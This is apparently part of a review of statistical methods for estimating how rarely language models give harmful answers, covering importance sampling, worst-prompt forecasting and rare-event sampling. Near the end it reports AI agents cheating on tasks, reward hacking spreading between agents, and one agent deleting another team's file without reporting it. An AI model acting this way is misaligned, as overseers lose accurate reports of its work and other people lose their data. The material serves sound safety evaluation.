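Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and most of the answers are refusals. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues drew them from a less safe variant of the model under test. Their estimate is:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

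Here x₁ to xₖ are the variant's answers, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels answer x harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer x has probability p(x) under the tested model and q(x) under the variant. The expected value of the average is Σ p(x)h(x), the probability we want, because the variant produces each answer with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the denominator.

Suppose the tested model has two possible harmful answers and otherwise refuses:

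| Answer | Probability in tested model | Probability in variant | Weight, p/q | Expected count in 1,000 samples | Count × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 200 | 0.08 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.3 | 0.000067 | 300 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | Not needed | 500 | 0 |

The estimate is (0.08 + 0.02)/1,000 = 0.0001, which is right, although half of the variant's answers were harmful. If the evaluator had drawn 1,000 answers from the tested model instead, they would have had a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

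The method can go wrong if the variant rarely gives a harmful answer that the tested model gives more often. Suppose the tested model also gives a harmful answer C with probability 0.0001, bringing the true total to 0.0002, but the variant gives C with probability only 0.00001. In 99% of runs of 1,000 samples, C will not appear, and the estimate will be around 0.0001, half the true value. In the other 1%, C will appear with a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to about 0.01, 50 times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but a typical one is too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation.

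In Angell and colleagues' tests, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. They also tested it on flattery and made-up facts, which can occur without a harmful request, using 20 questions for each. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than made-up facts.

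This is good evidence for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, but not much lower. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, and excluded requests that produced no harmful answers in those samples. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any practical amount of direct sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most leading systems.

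### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues next had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the models' safeguards. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

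Choosing the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates such changes, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Minor rewordings made little difference to the originality of ideas in Haase and colleagues' experiment or to the similarity of answers in Jiang and colleagues'. A change in wording can evidently leave typical outputs much the same while greatly changing the probability of rare ones.

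One prompt's elicitation probability is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use. Estimates for many prompts are more useful. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.9% of prompts are below the threshold, for example, the chance that at least one of 5,000 exceeds it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and reliably predicted the worst case among the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because a random split leaves rewordings of the same request on both sides, and because there were only about twice as many new prompts as evaluation prompts. A deployed model might receive a million times as many prompts as were used to evaluate it.

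### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues had already proposed a way to extrapolate further. They wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among, say, 90,000 prompts after testing only 900. They first convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, shows that for many distributions the logarithm of S becomes nearly a straight line at high scores:

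log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Now let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Then:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints log n − b in the last line, which appears to be a sign error.) Converting Q back to a probability gives a forecast of exp(−exp(−Q)) for the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it.

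The formula implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the riskiest prompt's elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts and finds that the riskiest has a probability of 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million, while the riskiest in 100 has one of 10⁻⁸. The size of the exponent falls from 8 to 6, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 4.5 and then about 3.4, so the forecast is 1 in 32,000 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 2,400 for the riskiest in 100,000.

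#### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers then compared forecasts from small sets of prompts with the results for much larger sets, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum.

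Across all the combinations of set sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, close enough to be useful, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average.

The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the evaluation prompts. Ordinary prompts are evidently a poor guide to the most dangerous ones, so fitting only the top of the distribution helps. But with only ten points, a different evaluation set can give a noticeably different line.

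Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance, because a program can calculate that from the model's token probabilities. A model could give the same information in many other ways, so the true chance of a harmful answer is higher. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and counted those that contained a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, partly because the probabilities covered a narrower range: an estimate from 100 samples is either zero or at least 1%. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentences with their own estimates, which would combine the two methods.

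All the evaluation prompts came from the same source as the prompts for which they were used to forecast harmful outputs. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. A forecast based on last month's prompts could therefore be accurate for similar prompts but wrong for new kinds.

Jones and colleagues also calculate aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when each prompt gets one answer:

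aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful output, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Looking only for the worst prompt would miss this risk, because no prompt is more dangerous than the rest.

### Filling in the tail of a histogram

The histograms in expressive range analysis become empty or unreliable at the edges, and quality-diversity search finds outputs there without showing how common they are. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from statistical physics that both finds rare outputs and estimates their probability. They wanted to know how often TinyStories-8M, a model that writes simple children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read. They scored its texts with a readability formula based on word and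 sentence length, in which a score of 1 suits a child of five or six and 14 suits a university student.

The method works by repeatedly editing a text:

1. Generate a continuation of a fixed opening and score it.
2. Cut the text at some point and have the model write a new ending.
3. Keep either the old text or the new one, using a rule that favours higher scores.
4. Repeat many times, gradually strengthening the preference for high scores.
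5. Combine the texts from every stage, weighting them to undo the preference.

At each stage, the sampler draws texts with probability proportional to p(x) · exp(c · s(x)), where s is the score and c is the strength of the preference. This has the same form as the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty, with readability in place of the reward. At c = 1, the probability of a text that scores 15 rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to one that scores 5. If the higher-scoring text was 100,000 times less likely under the original model, it is now only about 4.5 times less likely, so the sampler can collect many samples of both.

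Dorman and colleagues compared this with more than 4 million directly sampled texts, using about the same number of generated tokens for each method. The direct histogram had many empty bins in its tails, while the reweighted one had none over the same range and extended to texts orders of magnitude rarer. But doubling the length of the runs changed some of the estimates for the rarest texts by nearly their full value, so these estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

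Readability suits this method because texts can become harder to read by degrees. A yes-or-no harm label can't guide the sampler towards harmful texts, since all the harmless texts have the same score. Dorman and colleagues note that such cases need a smoother substitute score that rises as a text gets closer to the behaviour. The model is also tiny, with 8 million parameters, and the texts are only 100 tokens long.

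### Judging the estimates themselves

An estimator of rare events can fail by returning zero, as direct sampling often does. Many ways of scoring estimates use the logarithm of the estimate or divide by it, so a single zero makes the score infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite. If r is the true probability and s is the estimate, it is:

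loss = ∫ (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = r to t = s

The small number ε prevents division by zero, and α sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. With a negligible ε and α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives the same penalty as one ten times too high. With α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is about 4.8 times as large (6.70 against 1.40).

They tested a simpler kind of rare event, in which a random input makes a given token the model's most likely next token. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and the true values came from running the model on about 4 billion inputs. One of the methods they compared tended to overestimate the probabilities. Their own method used multilevel splitting, which expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of cases pass a mild threshold, a tenth of those pass a stricter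 one, and so on for six thresholds, the final probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

With equal penalties, multilevel splitting did better on two of three small models and about as well on the third. When underestimates were penalised more heavily, the method that tended to overestimate did best. Before choosing an estimator, an evaluator should therefore decide how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are usually too high when they are wrong, which by the same reasoning counts in their favour.

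### Behaviours that nobody has named

Each of these methods requires the evaluator to name the behaviour in advance and supply a way to recognise it, whether a judge model, a fixed sentence, a score or a target token. None of them can therefore estimate the probability of a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Importance sampling also requires a variant that shows the behaviour more often.

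Charts and clusters can reveal behaviours that nobody listed in advance, but only if those behaviours occur in the sample. A behaviour that occurs once in a sample of 10,000 outputs will be a single point, which a clustering program will usually treat as noise or absorb into a larger group.

The metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed are harmless, but they are a useful test. A language model read the answers and found more kinds of metaphor than the number of groups any clustering method produced. Many of these kinds were rare, and nobody had to list them beforehand. But the researchers had chosen what to ask about each answer, and the same question would not have revealed an insult or a security flaw.

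When Dorman and colleagues examined the texts with the highest difficulty scores, they found a kind they had not been looking for. The model had stopped telling a story and was repeating the syllable "ru" dozens of times, making one long word. It gave some of these texts fairly high probabilities, although they were unlike anything in its training data. Dorman and colleagues then counted repeated tokens, which let them detect such texts early with little computation.

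This suggests a practical approach of pushing the sampler towards the extremes of a general metric and reading what it produces. The approach can uncover a behaviour that nobody has named in advance, but only if that behaviour affects the metric. Dangerous advice in short, simple sentences would have had an ordinary readability score and stayed hidden. The syllable "ru" is also easy to notice, and subtler faults would take more careful reading.

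Users sometimes find problems that evaluators did not anticipate. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into categories. The model put 43.1% of them under "other misalignment". This is weak evidence that lists of named behaviours leave out a lot, because nobody verified the complaints, one complaint can have several labels, and the classifier may have overused the vaguest label.

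### When ordinary rates are enough

Many kinds of misbehaviour are common enough to count directly. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes one measuring how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a figure of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

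The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, so each model has at least 125 runs. With 125 independent runs, a rate of 62.8% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That is easily precise enough to distinguish Gemini 3.8 Flash from GPT-6.2 Astra without importance sampling or extrapolation. But 125 runs are too few to rank Astra above Sol. Even 1,000 runs would contain only about 8 cheating runs for one and 11 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

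A low average can also hide a high rate in one scenario. Astra's 0.8% could come from a small chance of cheating in every scenario, or from a 20% chance in one scenario and none in the other 24 (0.20/25 = 0.008). A company whose work resembles that one scenario would need to know which is true.

The same ambiguity affects Gray Swan's tests of resistance to attack, which report the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. If every attempt independently had a 1.4% chance, 100 attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. If 1.4% of attacks always worked and the rest never did, repeating a failed attack would never succeed. Sampling each attack many times would distinguish these cases.

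Even common misbehaviour is hard to count if the judge is unreliable or the conditions vary. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the records it examined from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Kouremetis's audit of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs on such exercises. The two figures have different denominators, but his results imply that about 15% of all runs were cheated successes (a 41.5% pass rate minus 26.1% solved honestly), which is still about 50 times NIST's rate. The gap may be due partly to better detection and partly to different models and test conditions. His strictest warning against cheating reduced it substantially overall but increased it in four models.

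Rates measured when agents run separately may not apply when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if they saw that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Multiplying a low rate from isolated tests by the number of agents would badly underestimate the total amount of cheating in such a network.
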